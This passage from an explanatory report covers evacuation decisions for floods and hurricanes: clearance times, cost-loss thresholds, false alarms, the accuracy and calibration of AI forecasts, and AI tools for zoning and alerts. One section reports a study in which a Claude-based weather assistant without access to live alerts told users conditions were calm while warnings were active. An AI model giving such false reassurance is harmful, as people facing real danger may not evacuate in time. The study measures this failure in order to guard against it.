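Researchers and government agencies calculate the program's clearance times in advance, in what FEMA calls hurricane evacuation studies. For Southeast Texas, a team from Texas A&M University and local agencies agreed on 88 scenarios and ran each through a traffic model, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Research collaboration helps Gulf Coast communities plan for the unpredictable* (2026). The results went into HURREVAC as a table. The team usually draws the edges of evacuation zones along highways and other features that residents know.

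*Hurrevac eXtended (HVX)* (Hallowell, 2023), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report on modernising the program, describes how one such traffic model works. The model estimates the number of vehicles from census figures and adds seasonal visitors. Vehicles enter the roads a few at a time at first, then in a rush, then gradually again. They slow down as traffic thickens, and some take other routes. The clearance time is how long it takes for every vehicle to reach a shelter or leave the area.

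This model already includes the delay before people set off. If a county takes its clearance time from such a model and then allows another four hours for people to get moving, it will count that delay twice and order the evacuation too early. Craig Fugate, a former head of FEMA, used an even broader definition when speaking to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023), counting from the official's decision until the last car is safe. An official needs to know which definition a tool uses for the clearance time it displays.

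The clearance times can also be out of date. When Lincoln Laboratory reviewed the program, the studies were on a 14-year update cycle, and each took two to five years to complete. The laboratory proposed updating some of the data every year and the full hazard analysis every five years. A coastal county can add many residents in 14 years, and if it hasn't expanded its roads enough to carry them, the true clearance time will be longer than the one in the program.

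Officials can use HURREVAC to see how long they can wait before ordering an evacuation, but they must still decide whether the storm is likely enough to hit to justify the order. A local emergency manager told Hallowell's team, "I make the best wrong decision that I can make."

Officials rely heavily on HURREVAC. The National Hurricane Program's *The State of HURREVAC* (2024) reports a record of about 5,000 simultaneous users, set during Hurricane Ian in 2022. Sacks (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the program had more than 30,000 users in all. In March 2026, an association of emergency managers warned that its contract was about to run out. *Emergency planners around the country are about to lose access* (Freedman, 2026) reports that FEMA replied that it was extending the contract and that the service was not at risk.

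Counties on inland rivers get less help. HURREVAC shows inland flood forecasts, but the evacuation studies deal mainly with storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. A county judge in the Texas hills would probably have to find a clearance time elsewhere.

### What the formula leaves out

The simple version of the cost-loss rule leaves out the danger of evacuating, which can be large. When Houston evacuated before Hurricane Rita in 2005, people sat in jammed traffic in extreme heat. By a count that Wiens and colleagues quote, 107 of the 120 deaths attributed to the storm happened during that evacuation. Rita then turned east and did not hit the city directly.

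An official can add these deaths to C. Suppose the crossings near the riverside streets have begun to flood, and each of the 600 residents has a one in 1,000 chance of dying on the way out. The 0.6 expected deaths add $6 million to C, which raises the threshold from 0.5% to about 20%. The order is therefore easier to justify early in the night, while the roads are dry, than later, even though the forecast will be better by then.

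Some people also find it much harder to leave. Evacuating costs an hourly worker who loses a shift and pays for a motel more than a salaried worker who stays with relatives, but a total of $250 a head doesn't show that difference. An order does little for a resident without a car unless somebody sends a bus. Residents who need hours to leave, like those in the retirement community in Altadena, have to start leaving earlier than their neighbours to get out safely.

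People also disagree about how much a life is worth, and some reject the question. For the deep, fast flood, the disagreement hardly matters, because valuing a life at $1 million instead of $10 million raises the threshold from 0.5% to 5%, which is still low. For the shallow flood, halving the value to $5 million pushes the threshold above 100%, so the county would never order an evacuation. An official who refuses to price lives can instead order people out when staying would probably kill more of them than leaving.

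The rule also assumes that the official wants the lowest average cost, which isn't the only reasonable aim. Bovermann, Dietrich and Koessler (2026), in *Impact-Based Decision Making in Flood Risk Management*, reviewed research on flood decisions and suggested several alternatives. One is robust decision making, which looks for a choice that has tolerable results under many different forecasts and so suits an official who doesn't trust any single probability. The review also found that many studies of flood decisions don't yet use such theories.

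### Do false alarms make people ignore later orders?

If a county always ordered people out at a 0.5% chance of flooding, about 199 of every 200 orders would be false alarms. Residents would almost certainly stop listening long before the flood came. How much one or two false alarms reduce people's willingness to follow later orders is disputed.

The formula can show how large the effect would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose that a false alarm costs F in lost trust. The official pays this only if the flood doesn't come, so the threshold becomes:

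p > (C + F) ÷ (L + F)

In the worst case for trust, the next order comes before another deep, fast flood. If 1% of residents ignore that order because of the earlier false alarm, F is 1% of $30 million, or $300,000.

| Residents who ignore the next order because of a false alarm | F | Order if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.5% |
| 1% | $300,000 | 1.5% |
| 10% | $3 million | 9.5% |
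| 50% | $15 million | 34% |

Residents may lose trust if officials order an evacuation and no flood follows. That is a good reason not to order one at a 1% chance of flooding, but not at 40%, even if half the residents would ignore the next order.

People also stay behind for reasons unrelated to false alarms. Wiens and colleagues list not noticing the order, thinking their home is safe, having nowhere to go, and refusing to leave a pet or a frail relative. In *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision-Making and Community Actions*, Tran, Huan and colleagues describe two disasters in which warnings failed for simpler reasons. In 2013, forecasters accurately predicted Typhoon Haiyan's landfall in the Philippines two days ahead, but many residents did not know what "storm surge" meant. In the 2021 floods in Germany and Belgium, many residents did not get a timely warning through official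 channels. An official who saw those residents at home might have wrongly blamed earlier false alarms.

False alarms are still worth avoiding, and an official can often do so by evacuating a smaller area, as South Carolina did. If the flood doesn't come, the official can explain why the order was reasonable. Waiting for certainty is more dangerous than a false alarm when the flood would be deadly.

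### How officials decide without AI

Emergency managers draw on knowledge that formulas leave out. Hoss and Fischbeck (2016) interviewed 17 of them in towns along rivers for *Increasing the Value of Uncertain Weather and River Forecasts for Emergency Managers*. The managers worked out what a forecast meant locally, suggested what to do, and used their contacts and reputation to get people to act. Forecast uncertainty was only one of many uncertainties they had to manage.

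Emergency managers are less impressive at handling probabilities. For *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues surveyed 231 county emergency managers in 29 states, about 17% of those they invited. The survey software randomly assigned each manager one of four versions of each scenario. The scenarios mostly concerned seasonal forecasts and damage to homes, so they are indirect evidence about urgent evacuation orders.

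In one scenario, a flood threatened a community of 1,000 homes. Some managers read that 1 out of every 10 homes could suffer severe damage, and 68% of them leaned towards activating a costly emergency plan. Others read that there was a 0.1 probability of such damage to homes, and only 39% leaned that way. The researchers attributed the gap to difficulty with numbers. That is probably part of the reason, but the two versions also differ slightly in meaning. The first suggests severe damage to about 100 homes, while a manager could read the second as a small chance of severe damage to all of them.

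In another scenario, which doesn't have this ambiguity, 100 homes were at risk and managers chose between a plan with a certain result and a gamble. When the certain plan was described as one that would "save exactly 25 homes", 65% chose it. Only 9% chose it when the same outcome was described as "the destruction of exactly 75 homes". Officials may therefore decide differently depending on whether a screen shows homes saved or homes lost.

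In the same survey, 64% of the managers who imagined missing a flood were worried about their jobs, compared with 18% of those who imagined acting on a false alarm. When a flood would be deadly, this fear and the cost-loss rule both favour acting even at a low probability of flooding. When it wouldn't be, the fear can lead a manager to recommend measures that cost more than they save.

Only 18% of the managers said a false alarm would make them less willing to act on a similar forecast, but 48% thought it would make a manager in another county less willing. Wernstedt and colleagues suspect that some managers gave flattering answers about themselves.

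Roberts and Wernstedt (2019) drew on the same national survey and found that managers' choices also depended on what they thought neighbouring counties were doing. Following a neighbour can be sensible if the neighbour has better information, but two counties that only watch each other learn nothing about the flood risk.

The best evidence on evacuation decisions themselves comes from two experiments by Noah Dormady and colleagues at Ohio State University, described in *Higher numeracy skills led to better hurricane evacuation decisions by government officials* (Arenschield, 2021). The participants were 81 emergency managers and other public safety officials, mostly from coastal states, and 227 students. They first took a test on probability and statistics. Then, as a simulated hurricane approached, they decided whether to evacuate, when, and which areas, with a new decision at each forecast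 update. The storm was Hurricane Rita with its identity hidden, so the researchers knew where it would strike and could check which areas each participant had evacuated needlessly or missed.

*Informational Determinants of Large-area Hurricane Evacuations* (Dormady, 2022) reports that managers who scored higher on a numeracy test were almost twice as likely as lower scorers to give their communities extra evacuation time, with a difference of 8.8 hours. Participants knowingly ordered out far more people than necessary, but this excess was less than half as large among the more numerate. The researchers could not assign numeracy at random, so the higher scorers may have differed in other ways, such as training.

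Participants were randomly assigned to see either limited forecast information or a fuller version with details such as wind speeds and alternative storm tracks, which makes the effect of the information easier to trust. The fuller version gave communities between 16.6 and 22.8 more hours to evacuate, and participants did not use the extra detail as a reason to wait. The added time came from earlier voluntary evacuations, in which officials advise people to leave without ordering them to. A single storm can't show whether acting earlier is worthwhile in general, because some storms that look like Rita two days out will miss.

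## How does AI forecast floods and storms, and how much warning does it add?

AI models have added about a day of useful warning for hurricanes and up to several days for rivers with good flow records. They have added much less for flash floods, which cause about 85% of flood deaths worldwide, according to the World Meteorological Organization. Officials need each forecast to give a probability, which they can compare with the cost-loss threshold, and an arrival time, which they can use to work out the latest safe time to order an evacuation.

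### How a learned river model works

A learned river model is a neural network that learns from past records how rain turns into river flow. Google's is one of the easier ones to examine because the company has published code for it. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes the version behind Flood Hub, Google's public flood forecasting website. A forecast takes four steps.

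1. Terrain. The model takes in 92 fixed facts about the basin, meaning the land that drains to one point on a river. They include slope, soil, forest cover and reservoirs.
2. Weather. It adds daily rain, temperature and snow for the past year, then forecasts for the coming week. Some of those forecasts come from GraphCast, an AI weather model built by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.
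3. Flow. The network works through the days in order and carries forward a running summary of the basin's condition. Networks of this type can learn from rain and flow records alone how snow builds up and melts. The output is a range of likely flows for each of the next seven days.
4. Flooded area. A second neural network turns the flow forecast into a map. Gauch (2026), in *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping*, shows its inputs: where the forecast ranks among flows at that gauge, and the last value of each map pixel. It gives the probability that the pixel will be wet.

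The network uses past river flow only during training. Engineers run it on decades of old weather data, compare its output with gauge measurements, and adjust it to reduce the error. They train one network on thousands of gauges instead of fitting a separate model to each river, so it can also forecast for a river without a gauge if the river's basin resembles basins that have gauges.

The model doesn't use live gauge readings. If the river is already two feet higher than the model's estimate, the forecast won't account for the difference, so someone has to check the forecast against the gauge.

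### The National Water Model

A physics-based model uses equations for how water soaks into soil, melts out of snow and runs downhill. The main American one is NOAA's National Water Model. Tran and colleagues report that it covers over 2.7 million stretches of river, compared with about 4,000 gauges in the older network. The model and regional forecast centres together provide a single forecast for the next 18 hours, a set of alternative forecasts for the next ten days, and an outlook of up to 30 days.

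The model uses terrain to map floods, whereas Google uses its second neural network. Graham and Speranza (2026) explain in *From Mapping to Prediction* that David Maidment, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, pictured the land along each river as horizontal layers that fill from the bottom. The map marks any ground below the forecast water level as flooded. Writing in September 2026 for Esri, which sells mapping software, Graham and Speranza expected the maps to reach nearly the whole US population the following month.

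The new tools have informed at least one evacuation. In July 2026, more than 20 inches of rain fell on the southern Edwards Plateau in Texas, and the forecast showed half the town of D'Hanis under water by dark. The forecast didn't come from a learned river model, but it was detailed enough to support an evacuation order. Sheriff's officers used bullhorns and went door to door to tell people to leave. Graham and Speranza say residents took the threat seriously partly because they remembered the Guadalupe flood a year earlier.

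Google's researchers compared their river model with global physics-based systems but not with the National Water Model, so their results give a Texas county little reason to prefer Google's model or the National Water Model over the other. A county with access to both should probably check both, since they are likely to make different errors.

### How accurate are the river forecasts?

Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries, covering areas where more than 2 billion people live, according to its white paper *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026).

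The most useful test for an official evaluated the previous version. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) defined a flood by how rarely a river reaches a given flow, not by whether water enters a house. A five-year flood, for instance, is a flow that the river reaches once in five years on average.

They tested the model at 5,680 gauges, each time on gauges and years that it had not seen in training. They compared it with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system, and measured two things:

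- the hit rate (researchers call it recall), which is the share of floods that the model forecast;
- precision, which is the share of the model's alarms that a flood followed. The rest are false alarms.

The F1 score combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. For five-year floods, the AI model's average score was 0.46 in the South West Pacific, its best region, and 0.21 in South America, its worst. GloFAS scored 0.15 in South America and 0.32 in Europe, its best region. The comparison somewhat favored GloFAS, because its developers had already tuned it to some of the test gauges.

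These scores are low. If the hit rate and precision are equal, a score of 0.46 means the model catches 46% of floods and 54% of its alarms are false. At 0.21, it catches about one flood in five, and about four in five of its alarms are false.

An alarm that is right one time in five can still justify an evacuation. In the hypothetical Texas case, the threshold for a moderate flood was 15%, so a 21% chance would be enough if a flow that high would reach the houses. Missed floods are more dangerous, because an official may take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the river is safe, when a hit rate of 21% makes it a very weak sign.

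The model's main benefit was five more days of warning. For floods that come every one, two or five years, its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, which were not highly reliable themselves.

Cohen and colleagues scored the current version by comparing forecast and measured flow on every day of the record, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the river's average flow. The median score was 0.83 for same-day estimates and 0.64 seven days ahead, on rivers whose past flow the model had trained on. They did not report hit rates or false alarms, and most days in the record had no flood, so an official can't tell from these scores how many floods the new version would miss.

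### Flash floods in cities

In March 2026 Google added forecasts of urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. Most flash floods happen away from any gauge, so Google had no flow record to train on. Its researchers used Gemini, the company's language model, to extract where and when floods had happened from news reports. Google Research's *Introducing Groundsource* reports that the resulting dataset captured 85% to 100% of the severe floods that GDACS, an international disaster alert system, recorded between 2020 and 2026.

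*Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a model that estimates whether a flash flood is likely within the next 24 hours in a 20-by-20-kilometre square. For this model, a flood is an event that a news outlet reported. The model covers only places with more than 100 people per square kilometre, so it would normally exclude a summer camp on a rural river.

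Zlydenko and Cohen show their model's accuracy by country on maps whose colour scale stops at 50%. They give exact figures only for the National Weather Service's flash flood warnings, which they scored on the same squares and 24-hour periods for comparison. The warnings had a hit rate of 22% and a precision of 44%. Zlydenko and Cohen say their model does about as well in many of the countries that flood most often.

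By this measure, the American warnings missed 78% of floods, and 56% of the warnings were false alarms. Their real record is probably better, because some floods never make the news. When the researchers hand-checked a sample of their own model's apparent false alarms, many were real floods. The scoring also leaves out much of what makes a local warning useful. The 1:14 a.m. warning for Hunt named a small area and came 106 minutes before flood stage, but it would score the same as an alert for any part of a 20-kilometre square at any time that day.

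The size of the square, 400 square kilometres (about 150 square miles), matters a good deal for evacuation. Suppose the chance of a flash flood somewhere in the square is 44%, and one in ten such floods reaches the riverside streets. The chance for those streets is then 4.4%. This is above the 0.5% threshold for a deep, fast flood, but the county would also have to order people out of every other street with similar odds. The alert is better used to decide who stays awake that night and to make sure the county judge can be reached by phone.

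### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

AI has made more difference to hurricane forecasting. A conventional weather model solves equations for the atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI weather model also starts from current conditions, but it uses patterns in decades of past weather to predict what comes next. This takes far less computing, so forecasters can run the model many times with small variations and count how often each outcome occurs.

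The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025, and its staff treat them as one more source of guidance. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that AI and physics models make different types of error, so forecasters learn more from both than from either alone.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which announced the laboratory's *Nature* paper that August, reports that the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind extent are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The laboratory tested the model against other leading weather models on storms from 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the model produced 50 scenarios at a time, and in 2026 it produces 1,000, up to 15 days ahead.

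Officials gain less than that full extra day, because they already use the Hurricane Center's official forecast, in which experienced people combine many models and which was already better than nearly all of them. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center's own review of 2025, compared the DeepMind model with the official forecast on the same storms. The model's tracks were slightly better than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and better from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. The model became available too late for the first few storms in each ocean. Forecasters could also see its output while they wrote the official forecast, so the two are not fully independent.

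DeepMind's model predicted storm strength about as accurately as the official forecasts at most lead times in the Atlantic in 2025. It did about as well as them again in the 2026 season up to September 6, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), but a method that blends several models did better than both.

Forecasters mention Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, more than any other case. Four days before landfall, the official track forecast was off by only 11 nautical miles, and NOAA ranked DeepMind's model as comparable to the official forecast or slightly better. Hogsett was careful not to judge a tool by one storm, and said the traditional models did better in other cases.

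Outside researchers have confirmed the gain in track forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared FGN, a DeepMind model, with the leading European physics-based system on 41 storms from 2025. FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's location in about 90% of them, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), by scientists at the European weather centre, describes this tendency as persistent across AI models.

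A forecast that understates a storm's winds can delay an evacuation. HURREVAC looks up a clearance time based on the storm's expected strength, and a stronger storm usually means more zones to empty. An official who used a raw AI forecast could therefore pick a clearance time that was too short. The risk is smaller with the official forecast, because the Center's forecasters can correct for the bias. Their forecasts also caught more cases of rapid strengthening between 2023 and 2025 than the models did.

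### Where AI adds the least warning

Small, steep catchments are the hardest case for evacuation. Nearing and colleagues found that their model generally did better in smaller basins, but it forecasts the average flow over a whole day, which can hide a short flood. If a creek runs at ten times its normal flow for two hours and at its normal flow for the other 22, the day's average is only 1.75 times normal. The Guadalupe at Hunt rose more than 27 feet in a little over two hours. An official could not have used even a perfect forecast of that day's average flow to decide when to empty the cabins.

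River flow is also harder to forecast in dry regions. In wet basins, soil and vegetation hold water back and release it slowly, which helps the model predict the flow. In arid basins, as Cohen and colleagues explain, the river responds to rain almost at once, so the flow forecast can hardly be better than the rain forecast.

Rivers without gauges gained much less from Google's latest upgrade than rivers with them. On rivers whose records were in the training data, the new version's forecasts six days ahead were about as good as the old version's same-day estimates. On other rivers, its forecasts were that good only one day ahead. Seven days out, the median score fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A county can narrow this gap by installing a gauge, but the model must be trained on some years of readings. People watching the river can use the gauge long before then.

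Flood models are difficult to test on unprecedented rain because the records contain nothing like it. Nearing and colleagues tested their model on floods up to the ten-year level, where it beat GloFAS at 49% of gauges and at least matched it at 76%. Ten-year floods are fairly ordinary, however. Tran and colleagues point out that record-breaking rainfall since the 1990s has departed substantially from historical patterns. Physics-based models have some advantage here in principle, because the same physical laws govern water flow in a record storm, but they too depend on rainfall forecasts.

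AI forecasts show signs of both strength and weakness in extreme events. Chalumeau and colleagues found that AI models' advantage over the physics-based system was larger near cyclones than across the globe, contrary to what many sceptics expected. On rivers, Cohen and colleagues found that adding AI weather forecasts improved the predicted timing of rises and falls in flow but understated the size of those changes, which is harmless on an ordinary day but lowers the predicted peak during a flood.

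Gauges also fail, often in the most serious floods, and the one at Hunt sent its last reading at 5:10 a.m. Google's model would keep running because it doesn't use live readings, but the official could no longer check its forecast against the gauge. A model that did use live readings would lose that input, so its screen should clearly show when the last reading arrived.

### Why an extra day matters more than an extra hour

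Extending good hurricane warning from two days to three is a 50% gain. The same proportional gain would add 53 minutes to Hunt's 106 minutes.

The coastal county from the previous section needs 40 hours to alert people and clear everyone out with a safety margin. Suppose its officials will act only on a forecast as accurate as the old two-day one. When that accuracy was available 48 hours before the winds arrived, they had eight hours to decide. If it comes at 72 hours, they have 32. The extra day lets them wait for four more official forecasts, announce the order in daylight, find buses for people without cars, and drop zones from the order if the track shifts. The county can't wait for an official warning, because the Hurricane Center issues those about 36 hours ahead, four hours too late. Fortune (2025) describes three to five days out as the period when evacuation orders and preparations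 begin, so accuracy gains then are worth more than gains the night before.

The invented riverside streets need three hours to evacuate, including a 20-minute margin. If they had Hunt's lead time, the county would be 74 minutes short with 106 minutes of warning and still 21 minutes short with 159, so a full evacuation by car would leave no margin. One unanswered telephone could also use up almost all of the 53-minute gain, since forecasters waited 52 minutes to reach Kerr County's sheriff's office.

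Those 53 minutes could still save many lives if people have already planned where to go and only have to walk uphill, which may take ten minutes. For a flash flood, such a plan will often help more than a better model.

### Does a 30% chance mean 30%?

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, a model is calibrated at 30% if the river floods on about 30 of every 100 nights when the model gave a 30% chance of flooding. If the river floods on 55 of them, the model's 30% forecasts are too low.

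The cost-loss rule is reliable only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the threshold for evacuating is 15% and the model gives 10%, so the county judge waits. If rivers have flooded on a quarter of the nights when the model gave 10%, the judge should have ordered an evacuation. The judge applied the rule correctly, but nothing on the screen would have shown that 10% was too low.

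The Hurricane Center publishes a check of how well its own forecasts of the chance that a storm will form match what happened. It made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, although storms formed somewhat more often than forecasts of 70% to 90% implied. In the seven-day forecasts, the probabilities between 10% and 30% were too low.

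AI models that produce many scenarios turn them into probabilities by counting. If 300 of 1,000 scenarios bring hurricane winds to a county, the forecast gives it a 30% chance. This works only if the scenarios vary as much as reality might differ from the forecast. When they are too similar, a county near the edge of the likely path may be hit in only 20 of 1,000 scenarios, or 2%, when its real chance is 8%. Chalumeau and colleagues found various calibration errors in the AI models they tested. Google's newer model has not solved the problem. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports small, consistent improvements in forecasts of track and strength, but the model's scenarios for strength and wind extent were more tightly bunched than its predecessor's. An official could therefore get a more accurate forecast but a less reliable probability.

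It is an open question whether events that Google's river model gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. The model produces a range of flows, but Nearing's and Cohen's teams both reduced that range to a single middle value before scoring it, so their accuracy figures do not show whether the model's probabilities are reliable.

Low probabilities matter most for deadly floods, but they are the hardest to check. If a model is calibrated, about five deep, fast floods should occur in every 1,000 nights forecast at the 0.5% threshold. A county with ten stormy nights a year would need a century to collect 1,000 nights. A vendor can pool results from many rivers to get enough data, but pooling can hide local errors. If the probabilities are too high in wet basins and too low in dry ones, the pooled record may look perfect even though a dry county gets too little warning every time.

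A good model has to be calibrated, but it also has to give high probabilities on the nights when a river floods and low ones on the rest. If a river floods on 1% of nights, a model that gives a 1% chance every night is perfectly calibrated but useless.

Before relying on a tool, a county should ask the vendor how often floods followed each stated probability on rivers of similar size, steepness and climate. A known error is fairly easy to correct for. If floods have followed 25% of the tool's 10% forecasts on such rivers, the emergency manager can write that beside the trigger in the county's plan, and the county judge can act on the corrected figure.

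## How do AI tools help choose zones, routes and alert wording, and do they save time?

Once a forecast justifies an evacuation, officials have to choose the area, check that people can leave by road in time, and write a message that people will act on. AI tools can help with each task and probably save time on some, but no controlled field comparison appears to have measured how much. Much of what companies sell as AI for this stage is ordinary mapping software.

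### Zones drawn in advance

Suppose the county judge in the Texas case decides at 2:00 a.m. to clear the riverside streets. Without zones, someone has to draw a line on a map, describe it in words, and hope that the deputies, the dispatcher and the residents all picture the same streets. With zone-based evacuation software, officials can do most of that work months before the emergency.

Shasta County, in northern California, has set up Genasys Protect, from the company that also supplied Los Angeles County. The county says its public safety agencies spent a few months working with its mapping team and the company to divide the county into named and numbered zones. In an emergency, officers select the affected zones on a map. Residents can then enter their address in a public version of the map to see whether they are under an order or a warning, which roads are closed and where the shelters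 are.

Selecting a zone doesn't need AI, because a zone is a shape in a database and selecting it changes its status on everyone's screen. Firehouse's *Central Texas Fire Departments Adopt Wildfire Technology* describes Genasys as an AI platform, but the function it explains in most detail is a lookup. In less than five minutes, the software uses public data to report the number of people, vehicles and homes in the chosen area, with separate day and night populations. A night-time count is useful for a flood at 3:00 a.m., but if the data cover only residents, the count will leave out holiday visitors and campers, such as the girls at Camp Mystic.

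Evacuation software uses AI to predict which zones the hazard will reach, or how long they will take to empty. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), the full report of RAND's market survey, found that the AI in evacuation products mostly detects and models hazards, analyses traffic and writes text. Delivering alerts, issuing orders and moving people still depend largely on fixed rules or humans.

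| Job | What usually does it |
|---|---|
| Drawing and naming zones | People using mapping software |
| Counting residents and vehicles | A database lookup |
| Predicting which zones fire or water will reach | A simulation, sometimes with machine learning |
| Estimating clearance time | A traffic simulation, sometimes with machine learning |
| Wording the alert | A person, a template or a language model |
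| Selecting zones and publishing the order | A person, then ordinary software |

The four fire departments in Firehouse's article are also adopting FiSci, an Australian product that simulates how a fire would spread under given weather, terrain and vegetation. One chief sees it mainly as a planning tool for identifying neighbourhoods at risk before a fire starts. Another called it "a sundial, not a watch". Treating its output as approximate is sensible until someone has checked the simulation against the real fire.

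Evacuation zones are drawn before anyone knows where the hazard will be, and their edges usually follow roads, so they can include people a flood would not reach. Suppose the riverside zone extends to the highway and includes another 600 people who live well above the river. Ordering the zone to leave now costs $300,000 instead of $150,000 and saves no more lives. For the moderate flood, the threshold for ordering an evacuation rises from 15% to 30%, so the county judge would wait for stronger evidence even though waiting endangers the people by the water. A county can avoid this by drawing its flood zones separately from its fire zones.

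Residents also have to know which zone they live in. Shasta County puts zone names and numbers in its alerts and asks people to look theirs up beforehand. Many won't have done so, and visitors almost certainly won't have. Someone who wakes to an order without knowing their zone has to find the map on a phone before packing, which adds to the delay that an order should reduce. Naming a couple of streets in the alert as well would help.

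### How a traffic simulation estimates clearance time

A county on an inland river may have no clearance time from HURREVAC, but a traffic simulation can estimate one for any area an official picks. Jensen and colleagues list products that predict congestion, choke points and clearance times, both for zones planned in advance and for zones drawn during the emergency. Genasys sells such a product, which runs on software from Ladris.

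The basic method is the same with or without AI, and resembles the traffic model behind HURREVAC's clearance times. The program puts the zone's vehicles on a road map, gives each one a departure time and a destination, and simulates the traffic until the last one has left. Vehicles queue wherever more arrive than the road can carry.

Machine learning can replace some of the guesses about vehicles, departure times and destinations with estimates from phone location data. A model trained on thousands of earlier simulation runs can also give an approximate answer in seconds, which helps officials compare several areas. But nearly all recorded traffic is everyday traffic, so it includes little data on families leaving at 3:00 a.m. in heavy rain or towing horse trailers.

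The riverside streets show how much the assumptions about behaviour matter. Suppose the 600 residents leave in 300 cars, and the only junction with the highway lets through 150 cars an hour in the rain. It then takes two hours for all the cars to get through. In the table, the residents' behaviour varies while the road's capacity stays the same.

| What people do | Cars through the junction | Clearance time |
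|---|---|---|
| They behave as the model assumes | 300 | 2 hours |
| Neighbours outside the zone leave too | 375 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Half the cars' owners bring a second car | 450 | 3 hours |
| The last few households set off three hours after the first | 300 | More than 3 hours |

If clearance takes three hours instead of two, the latest safe time to order the evacuation moves from 2:00 a.m. to 1:00 a.m., which is half an hour before the flood warning. A wrong assumption about second cars could lose more time than any software saves in choosing the zone or wording the alert. Officials should ask for a range of clearance times and the assumptions behind the longest one.

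A short clearance time can also result from people ignoring the order. If a third of residents stay home, the road empties sooner than predicted, but 200 people are still there when the water comes. The simulation also needs current data on which roads are open. If it sends cars over a low-water crossing that has already flooded, both the route and the clearance time are wrong.

The best way to check a model's clearance time is to run the model on a past evacuation and compare the result with traffic counts recorded at the time. A county should ask the vendor for this comparison, because RAND's researchers did not test how any product performs.

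### Summaries of incoming reports

There were plenty of reports before West Altadena's evacuation order, but nobody was free to put them together. Greenberg and Anderson found that combining such information was the top difficulty for emergency managers in places of every size. One rural manager described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise". A small-town official had to watch several platforms at once, and many of the systems can't exchange data.

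A language model can read hundreds of call notes, radio transcripts and posts and produce a page of text in a minute or two. Some platforms that emergency operations centres already use have added an assistant that does this. According to Jensen and colleagues, these assistants summarise the centre's status boards, write situation reports and answer questions in plain language.

Sorting reports is a safer job for a model than summarising them, because the official can still open the original under each label. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a language model that labels social media posts by type of event, whether they contain useful information, and the kind of humanitarian information in them. The team tested it on hand-labelled posts but hasn't yet used it in a live disaster, where rumours and repeats would be mixed in.

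AI summaries can invent or omit details, but they can also sound calm because the model never received the alarming data. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured this failure in a weather-preparedness assistant that its author had built for the public using Claude, Anthropic's language model. The work began in Tucson, Arizona, where a version without access to official alerts stated that there were none, although the National Weather Service had issued two, including a flash flood warning.

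Fadurudeen then replayed 69 cases in which a real alert was active, varying the model's instructions and whether it could see the alert.

- Without the alerts, 26 of the 69 answers (38%) implied that conditions were calm or that there was no immediate threat.
- Telling the model to disclose that it couldn't see live alerts did not help. The figure was 31 of 69 (45%), and the difference could easily be chance.
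- With the alerts, no answer gave false reassurance.
- With the alerts but only neutral instructions, the model raised at least some alarm in 28 of 32 other cases where no alert was active. The assistant's full instructions, which included a sentence telling it not to invent urgency, reduced this to none.

This was a small test of one model, and none of the alerts was of the most severe grade. Fadurudeen, who built the assistant, also judged its answers and rewrote the judging categories after a first pass. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to a county's software, but the basic problem probably does. If a summarising tool loses its connection to the river gauges, the model can't detect what is missing, and its summary may look like one from a quiet night.

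Most safeguards against outdated or misleading data are ordinary programming. The software can show the time of each source's last reading at the top of the page, withhold the summary when a source stops sending data, and filter out test alerts. An early version of Fadurudeen's data included ten tsunami warnings, all of them test broadcasts that the assistant could have presented to a user as real.

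### Drafting the alert

People write bad alerts under pressure. In *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, Snair, Miller and Erwin give the example of an alert for a simulated ammonia leak that told everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols", which meant they should stay indoors. Staff also have to fit the same message into several formats, including 90-character and 360-character phone alerts, broadcast messages, commercial texting services and social media.

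Language models are good at replacing jargon with plain words and cutting text to length. For the riverside streets, a model might produce: "Flood coming. Leave River St and Mill Rd NOW. Go uphill to the high school." An official can check every word of this 75-character message in a few seconds, but nobody can check a summary of 300 calls that quickly.

How much time AI saves depends on how many versions of an alert the county needs. It saves a minute or two on one short message, and in Kerr County the dispatcher was held up by waiting for permission, not by drafting. But five formats in two languages make ten versions, which would take one person half an hour at three minutes each. In the Texas case, half an hour's delay after 2:20 a.m. left 150 people on the riverside streets when the water arrived. A county could save most of that half-hour without AI by writing templates in advance and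 leaving blanks for the streets and times.

Models are weakest at writing the instructions, the most important part of an alert. *CrisiText* (2025), which introduces a dataset for training models to write warnings, treats a typical message as one sentence describing the threat and another telling people what to do. Models trained without official safety guidelines learned to describe the threat correctly but struggled to give accurate instructions. An agency should therefore supply approved instructions for each hazard and have the model fit them to the format.

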